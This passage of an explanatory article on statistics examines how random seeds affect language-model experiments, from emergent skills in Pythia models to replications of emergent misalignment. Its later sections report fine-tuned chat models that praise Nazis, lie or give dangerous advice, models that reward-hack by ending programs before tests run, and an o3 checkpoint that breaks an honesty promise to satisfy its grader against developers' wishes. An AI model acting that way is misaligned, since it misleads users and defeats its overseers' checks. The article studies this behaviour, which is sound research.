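where L_i is the loss on token i. This measure has no cut-off between right and wrong, so a small change in the network's probabilities can't make it jump. In addition, the two clusters remained. In counting, the failed runs spread out into a broader and less distinct peak.

### Relearning how to answer multiple-choice questions

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

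When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the half-billion-weight model scored close to 0%. They scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options because they did not produce valid answers. With 10% MMLU questions, the runs split into a cluster near 0% and a cluster at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers. Zhao and colleagues confirmed it with *Hartigan's dip test*, which measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest distribution with a single peak. The result (p < 0.001) is evidence against a single peak, but it doesn't show how many clusters there are or what separates them. In some other conditions, the loss revealed clusters among the low-scoring runs that accuracy had hidden, which is the opposite of what the scoring explanation predicts.

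This experiment is weaker evidence about pretraining than the ones on addition and counting. All 80 runs kept the same pretrained weights outside the output layer, so they leave out most of the variation that new pretraining runs would have, but replacing the output layer may have made failures more common than in normal training. The models also had to recover an ability that the original Qwen2.5 already had. The clusters differ mainly in whether the models relearned the answer format, and a model in the better cluster may use the right format and still answer no better than chance.

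With 10% MMLU questions, the larger model, which has 1.5 billion weights, consistently scored around or above chance. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size, but they trained it for five epochs and the smaller model for only two, so the extra training may explain part of the difference. They also give the number of runs of the larger model as 80 in the main text but 20 in an appendix.

### What it means for a size to cause an ability

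A comparison of model sizes is a retraining contrast that changes the number of weights. With one run per size, researchers can't tell whether smaller models are unable to learn a skill or just learn it less often. Even if all ten runs at a given size fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

The results on addition and counting support parts of both explanations. Networks needed a minimum size to learn the skill, as the first explanation holds. Above that minimum, size changed how often networks learned it, and many networks failed to learn it while others of the same size succeeded. In support of the scoring explanation, accuracy does exaggerate some jumps, and the average over many seeds changed more smoothly than single runs did. But scoring can't explain why the losses of runs of the same size formed two clusters.

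The experiments do not show how many of the well-known jumps in large models came from the choice of seed, because that would require training those models repeatedly with different seeds. Among the small grammar networks, the larger ones varied more between seeds. With three layers, accuracy formed a single cluster around 70%, while with six layers the runs split between the two rules.

### When each run acquires a skill

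With the PolyPythias checkpoints, researchers can follow a skill through training in ten seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for four simple skills. One was copying, in which the model is given a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. The others were repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

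They tested each skill with a single example and counted the skill as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model gave the right token the highest probability. They found that checkpoint with a search that assumes a model never loses a skill once it has it, and they report that this assumption held in practice.

Models of the same size trained from different seeds acquired the same skill at very different times, and some small models never acquired it. All ten runs with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned the copying example, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Identifying who receives something was harder. Most seeds often lacked this skill even at around the size of GPT-2 small (124 million weights), the model in which earlier researchers had analyzed it.

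The probability of the correct token stayed low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints. At the same time, some attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to following a clear pattern. In copying, one head came to attend to the previous token and another to the position in the first string that the model had to copy from.

To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues used *patching*. They recorded the attention patterns at the first checkpoint with the skill and inserted them into the checkpoint before it, without changing the weights. Patching up to 16 heads recovered most of the jump, and patching more heads had a larger effect. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do most of the rest of the computation when given the right attention patterns.

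This brings the skill forward by only one checkpoint, usually 1,000 steps or about two billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that the same patterns would work much earlier in training. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the same example. The result therefore shows that these patterns are sufficient for that example, but it doesn't rule out other ways of solving it.

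Relying on single examples also limits the findings. Even within one run, a model became able to copy different strings at different times, so "the model can copy" covers several events. A further comparison of the 410-million-weight models included only the seven of ten seeds that could copy every test string. In these seven, the sets of 16 most important heads for two strings overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads, so the strings share part of their mechanism.

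Smaller experiments support the idea that finding the right attention pattern is the difficult step. Baherwani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to calculate each of 16 output bits from three particular input bits. The networks learned the output bits in sudden steps, and the order depended on the seed. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right input bits, the networks learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

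Baherwani and colleagues also tried to make skills appear earlier by training models on artificial sequences before ordinary text. Two of the skills tended to appear earlier, but the effect on continuing a list was inconsistent. They used only four seeds, which they warn is too few for firm conclusions when the timing varies so much between runs.

### Stable averages and split abilities

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language model pretraining is largely stable, while Zhao and colleagues find runs that split into two clusters. The results are compatible because a test score usually combines many abilities, so gains and losses can cancel out, as they did for BERT on MNLI. Suppose a score is the average over a set of skills, and each run has a 50% chance of acquiring each skill independently. The standard deviation of the score across seeds is then 50 points with one skill, 5 points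 with 100 skills, and 1.6 points with 1,000, even though each skill is equally unpredictable in all three cases.

In the Qwen2.5 experiment, as on HANS, the answers were not independent. Every MMLU answer depended on knowing the answer format, so a run that did not learn it failed almost the whole test.

Across 80 seeds, Zhao and colleagues found that the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak, while loss on MMLU was clearly clustered. Their conditions were close to the point where success becomes possible, which is where runs are most likely to split. With much less or much more MMLU data, nearly all the runs behaved the same way. Van der Wal and colleagues did not select their tests to be near such a point, and they plotted the median and the middle half of the seeds, which can hide a small group of runs that behave differently.

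The kappa of about 0.5 fits this explanation, since it shows that runs with similar scores still disagree on many questions. It doesn't prove the explanation, because two models can also disagree on questions where both are close to guessing.

### Repeated runs at seven billion weights

Evidence from larger models is scarce. In the biggest set of repeated pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues list, Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with the design of Llama 2, Meta's open language model. They trained each seven-billion-weight model from a different seed on 210 billion tokens of text. They analyzed 21 checkpoints but had not released them when van der Wal and colleagues wrote, so other researchers could not test the models for specific skills the way Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia.

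Zhao and colleagues cite these ten runs as evidence that results on out-of-distribution tests can vary substantially between seeds even in larger models. The variation may therefore not disappear with size, although the larger Pythia models agreed more closely on the next token than the smaller ones.

The main obstacle to collecting more evidence is the compute needed for training. That compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so one of these seven-billion-weight runs took about 12 times as much as a PolyPythias run at 410 million weights.

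## Fine-tuned chat models and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a language model takes far less compute than pretraining one, so repeating it is practical. But many researchers repeat it only two or three times, and some calculate their error bars from the thousands of answers they sampled from those few models. This matters for the much-discussed finding that training a chat model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated questions.

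### Insecure code and two control datasets

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this *emergent misalignment*. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

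The experiment is a retraining contrast with two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*:

- *Secure* has the same requests but answers them with safe code. It controls for the effect of fine-tuning on code at all.
- *Educational-insecure* has the same flawed answers, but the user asks for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. It controls for the flawed code itself, so only the apparent intent differs.

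Models fine-tuned on either control dataset did not misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues suggested that intent explains the difference, because an assistant that supplies flawed code on request need not be malicious.

Betley and colleagues measured misbehaviour by having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that such rates also depend on the judge and the cut-offs. Rates are therefore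 hard to compare across studies, but comparisons within a study are safer because they use the same questions and judge.

### What a thousand answers from one model can show

Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, reused the three datasets. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, with seven seeds on the educational-insecure data and seven on the secure data, and calculated error bars over seeds. On the ordinary questions, both groups had misalignment rates near zero, as in the original study. When the questions came with a note about preparing class materials, the rate rose to 7.1% for the educational-insecure models and stayed near zero for the secure ones. In GPT-4o the educational-insecure rate was only 0.3%. At least in GPT-4.1, then, the legitimate request in the training data had hidden some of the misbehaviour without removing it.

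In another experiment from the same paper, behaviour varied widely between seeds. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. To keep the model from adopting this persona in general, they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example. This worked in nine of ten runs. They then told the models from those nine runs to be funny when roleplaying and asked for their names. Some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

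Each model was asked 1,000 times, which estimates its rate to within about three percentage points. But a study of only one of these models could have reported 0% or 90%, depending on the model, with equally small error bars. Leaving out the tenth run also limits the results to runs in which the protection worked. With one failure in ten runs, the 95% interval for the true failure rate is 0.3% to 45%.

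The general formula is short. Suppose a dataset produces models that misbehave at an average rate p, and σ is the standard deviation of this rate across seeds. If researchers train K models and sample n answers from each, their estimate of p has variance

σ²/K + (p(1 − p) − σ²)/(Kn).

In an invented example, models fine-tuned on the same dataset with different seeds misbehave in an average of 20% of their answers (p), with a standard deviation of 8 points between models (σ). An estimate of p from 800 answers by one model has a standard deviation of 8.1 points. Treating those answers as independent evidence about the dataset would incorrectly give 1.4 points. The 800 answers estimate p about as precisely as 24 answers, each from a separately trained model. Taking 80 answers from each of ten models would reduce the standard deviation to 2.9 points.

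### Ten seeds on standard language tasks

The same problem affects ordinary fine-tuning. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with about 350 million weights, and Llama 3.2, with about 3 billion. They used ten seeds for each task, and took the tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. For Llama they used *LoRA*, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

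They measured the spread of scores and the *consistency* of single predictions, which is the share of test examples on which two runs give the same answer, averaged over all 45 pairs of runs. (The paper calls its measure of spread a variance, but the formula gives a standard deviation.) These are some of the results, in percent, with the standard deviation in points:

| Task | RoBERTa: accuracy (standard deviation) | Consistency | Llama: accuracy (standard deviation) | Consistency |
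|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP: are two questions duplicates? | 92.0 (0.06) | 95.6 | 89.4 (0.09) | 96.6 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a text | 83.1 (7.35) | 86.8 | 72.5 (1.62) | 81.1 |
| COPA: choose a cause or effect | 73.0 (16.83) | 64.9 | 84.2 (5.17) | 86.8 |
| RTE, in GLUE | 85.0 (1.48) | 91.1 | 85.9 (3.34) | 88.8 |
| RTE, in SuperGLUE | 72.9 (16.67) | 70.1 | 68.7 (2.77) | 71.7 |

On QQP, RoBERTa's accuracy hardly changed between seeds, yet two runs disagreed on 4.4% of the questions. On BoolQ, Llama's accuracy varied much less than RoBERTa's, but its individual predictions were less consistent. Accuracy can therefore stay similar across seeds while individual answers change, as happened when McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times. Two chat models with the same misalignment rate may likewise misbehave on different questions.

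RTE, the inference task, appears in both collections, but RoBERTa's spread was 11 times as large in the SuperGLUE version, presumably because the fine-tuning settings differed. The SuperGLUE results would fit four runs stuck near 53%, barely better than guessing, and six near 86%. This is a guess, because Bui and colleagues publish only the averages, but a few failed runs would explain such a spread more naturally than ten runs scattered evenly around 73%.

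### Replications of emergent misalignment

The basic effect replicates well in GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on correct and incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, as well as on secure and insecure code. They plotted three seeds for each dataset. Only the incorrect datasets led to broad misalignment. Three seeds would be few for a single dataset, but the same contrast held in every area, so chance variation between seeds can't explain it. The paper also found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This is less certain, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, which the judge counted as incoherent.

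Smaller open models give weaker and less regular results. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two seeds for all but one of them. They sampled three completions for each of 240 unfinished sentences and had a judge score them from 0 to 10. The table gives the secure model's average minus the insecure model's, so a positive number means that insecure code made the model worse:

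| Model (billions of weights) | One seed | Other seed | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671) | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B (235) | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B (70) | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671) | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent |
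| Qwen3-30B-Base (30) | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (70) | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | None |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the 12 models reliably become misaligned. This is useful evidence against treating the effect as universal, but the count depends on a strict rule that requires a significant result with both seeds. If a real effect reached significance in half of all runs, it would meet this rule only a quarter of the time, and the model with one seed could not have met it.

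The p-values are also calculated with individual answers as the unit of analysis. Each p-value comes from a test of whether two particular models differ, so a significant result with only one seed doesn't show that the seeds differ. For the three "inconsistent" models, the gap between seeds is only about 0.7 to 1.8 standard errors, assuming the answers were equally noisy in both runs. Random variation in the sampled answers could easily produce gaps of that size.

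The clearest sign of seed variation is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is labelled as showing no effect. Fine-tuning on insecure code made it slightly worse with one seed and slightly better with the other. The published p-values imply that noise in the answers alone would produce a gap this large between seeds only about once in 200 comparisons. There were 11 such comparisons, so this is suggestive but not conclusive.

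Schreiber and Goldstein also recommend stopping training early, because models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. But the safe stopping point can depend on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 of 40 in one run, which preserved 97% of the coding task, and step 12 in the other, which preserved 75%. They counted a checkpoint as safe if the difference was not significant, so some checkpoints may have passed only because there were too few answers to detect a difference.

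Larger models seem more likely to become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment in all four of the large models it tests, including Qwen3-235B. By contrast, Nadaf tested a model with 14 billion weights and did not find the original ordering, in which insecure code causes more misalignment than educational code. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%. Size is not the only factor, though. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they tested became significantly misaligned. That advice overlaps with their test questions about harm and safety, so it is a less demanding test of whether misbehaviour spreads.

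Not every replication found large differences between runs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset to look for runs that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no strong examples.

Running more seeds would not fix every weakness in this evidence. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with bad financial advice and found that as few as 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the lengths were matched, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. More seeds on the original data would have reproduced the rapid recovery without revealing that answer length was largely responsible.

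### When the starting weights are the cause

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduced the phenomenon of that name and reported that a trait passes from a teacher model to a student model mainly when the two share an initialization. The initial weights are therefore part of the explanation, whereas in most comparisons between retrained models, researchers treat variation in those weights as noise and average it away.

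The student models in Tang, Anand and Paulo's experiments fit this pattern. They picked up a teacher's favourite animal from its number sequences far more often when they shared the teacher's initial weights than when they shared only its data order. To test a claim like this, researchers have to choose which runs share initial weights, because drawing a new seed for every model and averaging the results would hide the effect.

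A shared start is not enough on its own, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, gave the teacher its preference through a *system prompt*, an instruction placed before the conversation, and discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and separators. LoRA, which they used to train the students, replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

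where training changes only the narrow matrices B and A, α sets the size of the change, and the *rank* r limits how complex it can be. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5, with seven billion weights, at many ranks. The chance that an answer mentioned a wolf was 8.9% before fine-tuning. It reached 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also nearly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. The rank-32 students mentioned a wolf in only 12.9% of answers when the researchers removed the standard Qwen prompt.

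Even so, subliminal learning may not be just a LoRA artifact. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's models, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes OpenAI's fine-tuning service as training all the weights. This evidence is uncertain because, as Nief and colleagues point out, OpenAI does not publish the details.

Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the teacher's numbers affected the result much more than the seed used to train the student. Training twenty students on one set of numbers would therefore miss the largest source of random variation. For most experiments, they generated six sets and based their error bands on those.

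The starting weights matter for emergent misalignment too, because every fine-tune of GPT-4o begins from the same pretrained model. Chang and colleagues found that models behave much more alike when they share a pretraining run. When they tested which attacks get past safety training, models from separate pretraining runs on the same data were only slightly more alike (a correlation of 0.811) than models pretrained on different data (0.779). Repeated fine-tunes of GPT-4o can therefore show what insecure code does to GPT-4o, but not what it would do to a second GPT-4o pretrained from a new seed.

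### Reinforcement learning with several runs

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests run. Models that learn this can also become broadly misaligned.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether they could prevent the broader misalignment. They trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. The documents made the misalignment worse. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them.

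The error bars in their main chart come from pooled answers, which can understate the variation between runs, but they also tested the difference using one average per run. There are 126 ways to choose which four of the nine runs had the documents, and only the actual choice gives a difference this large, so p = 1/126 ≈ 0.008. This supports a claim about the effect of repeating the reinforcement learning, although all four runs with documents seem to have started from the same document-trained model. If so, a peculiarity of that model would affect all four.

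### Stages of a single run

Researchers rarely train the largest models even four times. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, to find out whether training had made the model more inclined to do what it believes its grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers.

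A model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer behave identically when the two want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on artificial documents with opposite claims. In one version the grader rewards some behaviour f and the developer prefers the alternative. In the other version the preferences are reversed. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates of f in the two copies, the measure is

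Δ = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

A positive Δ means that the model's behaviour shifts toward what the grader is said to reward. In one test, the model has promised to be honest but can finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. At a late checkpoint, it broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. At an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Δ was therefore about 4.2 at the late checkpoint and 0.7 at the early one.

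Each rate comes from about 300 answers, and the error bars cover only the sampling of those answers. A gap of 78 points is far too large for sampling noise to explain. The researchers also set other authorities against each other, such as users against developers, and those gaps changed comparatively little during training. This makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any document.

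A broader test used 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style. On average, the model again sided more with the grader later in training. However, at each checkpoint, all 14 evaluations use the same six document-trained models for a given pair of authorities. A peculiarity of one of those models can affect every evaluation, so the 14 results are not independent replications.

All the checkpoints also come from one run. Let μ(t) be the average Δ at time t over all the runs the procedure could produce, and u(t) the amount by which this run differs from that average. Comparing an early time t₁ with a late time t₂ gives

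[μ(t₂) − μ(t₁)] + [u(t₂) − u(t₁)].

Unlike comparing two unrelated models, comparing checkpoints from the same run cancels out any peculiarity that stays constant throughout the run, but not one that develops during training. Testing more checkpoints would trace this run's path more precisely but wouldn't separate μ from u. Another run might start following the grader earlier, later or not at all, just as Pythia models with different seeds acquired the same skill at very different times.

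The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that reinforcement learning can increase this tendency, since it did so in this run. It doesn't show how often that happens or how large the increase usually is. Højmark and colleagues go further and predict that the tendency will grow in future models, based partly on other trends, such as the growing scale of reinforcement learning. They also tested a second model, gpt-oss-120b, and found that the average shift towards the grader was 86 points in a version trained to reward-hack, compared with 33 in the original. That strengthens the link between reward hacking and following the grader, but it does not repeat the comparison between early and late stages of a run.

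## How many seeds a retraining contrast needs

Five runs per condition are plenty for some retraining contrasts but nearly useless for others. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tunes GPT-2, a small language model, on text that either amplifies or attenuates the evidence that speakers avoid using certain verbs in one sentence pattern. Five seeds were more than enough because the difference between the amplified and control conditions was much larger than the variation between seeds. The model's preference shifted by +0.73 on the paper's scale with amplified evidence and by +0.03 in the control condition, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.07 and 0.03 respectively.

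Kirouane and Petrocheilos, by contrast, could not do enough runs to detect even their largest effect, 6.3 points. The accuracy of their Greek reasoning model had a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs per condition to detect that effect and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points.

Researchers therefore have to calculate the number of seeds for each contrast. It depends mainly on the size of the effect relative to the variation between seeds, and the calculation is different when each run can only succeed or fail.

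### Effects on an average score

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, which is the *significance level*. They also want a good chance, often 80%, of detecting a real effect of the size they care about, which is the *power*. Let σ be the seed spread, Δ the true effect on the average score, and n the number of runs per condition. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To count as significant, it has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

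Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), so n ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)².

This treats the spread as known. In practice researchers estimate it from the same runs and use a *t-test*, which allows for that extra uncertainty and needs slightly more runs:

| True effect | Runs per condition, from the formula | With a t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 spreads | 4 | 6 |
| 1 spread | 16 | 17 |
| Half a spread | 63 | 64 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs. For 90% power, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos used, the 16 in the formula becomes 21.

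With three runs per condition, a t-test has 80% power only for effects of at least about 3.1 spreads. This minimum falls to 2.0 with five runs, 1.3 with ten and 0.9 with twenty. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text by pretraining a 400-million-weight model five times on each version. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, about 3.3 spreads apart, so five runs were enough to detect the difference (p < 0.001).

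A small experiment that finds no effect may have missed a large one. With three runs per condition, the 95% interval extends about 2.3 times the standard deviation between seeds to either side of the measured difference. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) handles this well. Its main claim is that a constraint on the weights brings no gain, and most of its settings have three seeds, so it reports the largest improvement that each 95% interval allows.

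### When pairing saves runs

When both runs in a pair start from the same checkpoint and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the number of pairs is

n ≈ 16 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/Δ)².

If paired runs have a correlation of 0.75, detecting an effect as large as the spread between seeds takes 4 pairs instead of 16 runs per condition, or about 7 pairs with a t-test. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed if the paired runs are uncorrelated.

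Pairing runs by seed makes the difference between two conditions noisier if their results are negatively correlated across seeds. In the GPT-2 experiment, the seeds that raised the preference most when the evidence was amplified also lowered it most when the evidence was attenuated. The correlation between the two conditions is −0.97 in the published results for five seeds. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.12 when we subtract seed by seed, but would be 0.09 if the runs were independent.

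If two networks have weight matrices of different shapes, their initial weights are unrelated even when they share a seed number, so sharing the seed does not pair them. If the shapes match, the networks start alike, but researchers have to check whether they are still correlated after training.

Runs with the same seed did stay correlated across conditions in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, a study by Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026). They fine-tuned a speech recognizer at several levels of audio compression and measured how unequal its error rates were between groups of speakers. Every run started from the same trained weights, and the tensor shapes were the same at every level. In a grid of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8.3%. These shares imply a correlation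 of about 0.9 between levels, so pairing runs by seed would have cut the number needed to compare levels by about 90%.

But three seeds are weak evidence for such a high correlation. Ginjala and colleagues report p = 0.009 from a test that shuffles the seed labels within each compression level. Three seeds can be matched across three levels in only 36 distinct ways, so this kind of test can't give a p-value below 1/36, or about 0.028, which makes the result only just significant.

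### Runs that succeed or fail

Some properties are either present or absent in a run, and some scores form two clusters, as they did for small networks learning addition. In both cases, the natural measure is the share of runs that succeed. With few runs, researchers can compare two shares using *Fisher's exact test*, which counts how many of the possible arrangements of successes are at least as lopsided as the observed one.

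With three runs per condition, Fisher's exact test can never give a significant result at the 0.05 level. Even if all three runs in one condition succeed and all three in the other fail, p = 0.10, because two of the 20 ways to choose which three of six runs succeed separate the conditions completely. With four runs per condition, complete separation gives p = 2/70, or about 0.03, but a single exception makes the result non-significant. If the true success rates are 90% and 10%, four runs per condition separate completely only 43% of the time. With seven runs per condition, the result can be significant despite some exceptions, and the power rises to 84%.

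Less extreme differences take far more runs. If p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and p̄ is their average, the number per condition is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

To tell a success rate of 80% from one of 50%, this gives 39 runs per condition, and the exact test needs about 45.

The limit for three runs also applies to continuous scores if the test uses only their ranking. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training a model with half a billion weights, using three seeds for each. The worst run with one method beat the best run with the other by 3 to 4 points on the main accuracy measure. The ranking alone gives p = 0.10. The evidence for a real difference is much stronger than that because the runs within each condition differed very little, but a test that uses this information must assume a shape for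 the distribution, such as a bell curve.

For paired runs, an exact test can try every combination of signs for the pairs' differences and count how often the total is at least as large, in either direction, as the observed total. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, uses this test with the training seed, not the test question, as the unit of replication. The smallest possible p-value with n pairs is 2/2ⁿ, which occurs when all the pairs change in the same direction, so significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six pairs. If each run is scored only as a success or failure, only pairs whose two outcomes differ count towards the six.

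Testing many comparisons again raises the number of seeds needed. The same study groups its comparisons into families and lowers the significance threshold within each one. In a family of 15, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033, which requires at least ten pairs.

Other claims concern a single procedure, such as "training on this data makes models misbehave". If all n runs show the property, the 95% lower bound on its true share is

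0.05^(1/n).

If every run has a property, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of runs that have it is 55% for five runs and 74% for ten. A two-sided 95% interval starts lower, at 48% and 69%. Five out of five is therefore good evidence that misbehaviour is common, but not that it is nearly universal. Showing that at least 95% of runs have the property, with the same one-sided confidence, takes 59 runs without an exception.

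### How much of the spread is test-set noise

Jordan gives a formula for separating test-set noise, which a longer test can reduce, from real differences between networks. With many runs scored on the same n questions, an unbiased estimate of the true variance between seeds is

n/(n − 1) × [variance of the test scores − (1/n²) × sum of the variances on single questions].

The subtracted term is the variance the scores would have if each run's errors on different questions were independent. Any variance beyond that means some runs are better or worse across many questions at once.

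Jordan applied this to two sizes of BERT, fine-tuning each 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. The last column shows how many runs per condition the formula for average scores gives for an effect of 0.8 points, first on the existing test and then on an unlimited one:

| Model | Standard deviation on the test | Estimated true standard deviation | Runs for a 0.8-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 16, then 2 |
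| BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 123, then 107 |

A longer test would remove the need for most of the extra runs with BERT-Base, although two runs per condition would be too few to estimate the spread between seeds. It would hardly help with BERT-Large.

Jordan argues that much of the variation between runs is harmless. He shows that some of it is unavoidable if the runs are *calibrated* as a group, meaning that among examples that 70% of runs label positive, 70% really are positive. Suppose there are two labels and a share q of runs labels an example positive. The variance between runs on that example is q(1 − q). With calibration, the average error on such examples is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, exactly twice the variance. The test-set part of the variance between runs is therefore about

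(error rate)/(2n).

Jordan's formula, which uses the error rate and the number of test examples, predicted the variance in test accuracy between runs in 511 two-label image tasks (R² = 0.996). For a 10% error rate and 1,000 test examples, it gives a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, even if all the networks are equally good. Jordan concludes that if every run has the same underlying performance, researchers can safely train just one network per configuration.

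That is a reasonable conclusion for fully trained image classifiers on familiar images. Jordan excludes unstable training and out-of-distribution tests, but retraining contrasts often measure out-of-distribution behaviour. Ginjala and colleagues found that the speech recognizer's error rate varied across six seeds by only 0.04 points on recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on a more varied collection. When they enlarged their test of accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the usual error bar became nine times narrower, while the standard deviation between seeds barely changed (from 1.27 to 1.22).

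Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated how seed variation affects comparisons between medical imaging models. They assumed a standard deviation of one point between seeds and added this variance for both models to the usual test-set error. The difference between two models, each trained once, then has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points, however large the test set. If one model leads by a point, there is about a 24% chance that its method is no better on average. The assumed spread may be too high. It comes from studies with only 16 to 188 test cases, so some of it is probably test-set noise, which the simulation then counts twice.

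### How well a few runs measure the spread

Every calculation so far relies on the seed spread, and three to five runs measure it very poorly. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Its last column shows what the uncertainty means for a researcher whose pilot experiment suggests 16 runs per condition:

| Runs in the pilot | True spread, as a multiple of the measured one (95% interval) | Runs really needed |
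|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4 to 630 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 6 to 130 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 8 to 53 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 9 to 34 |

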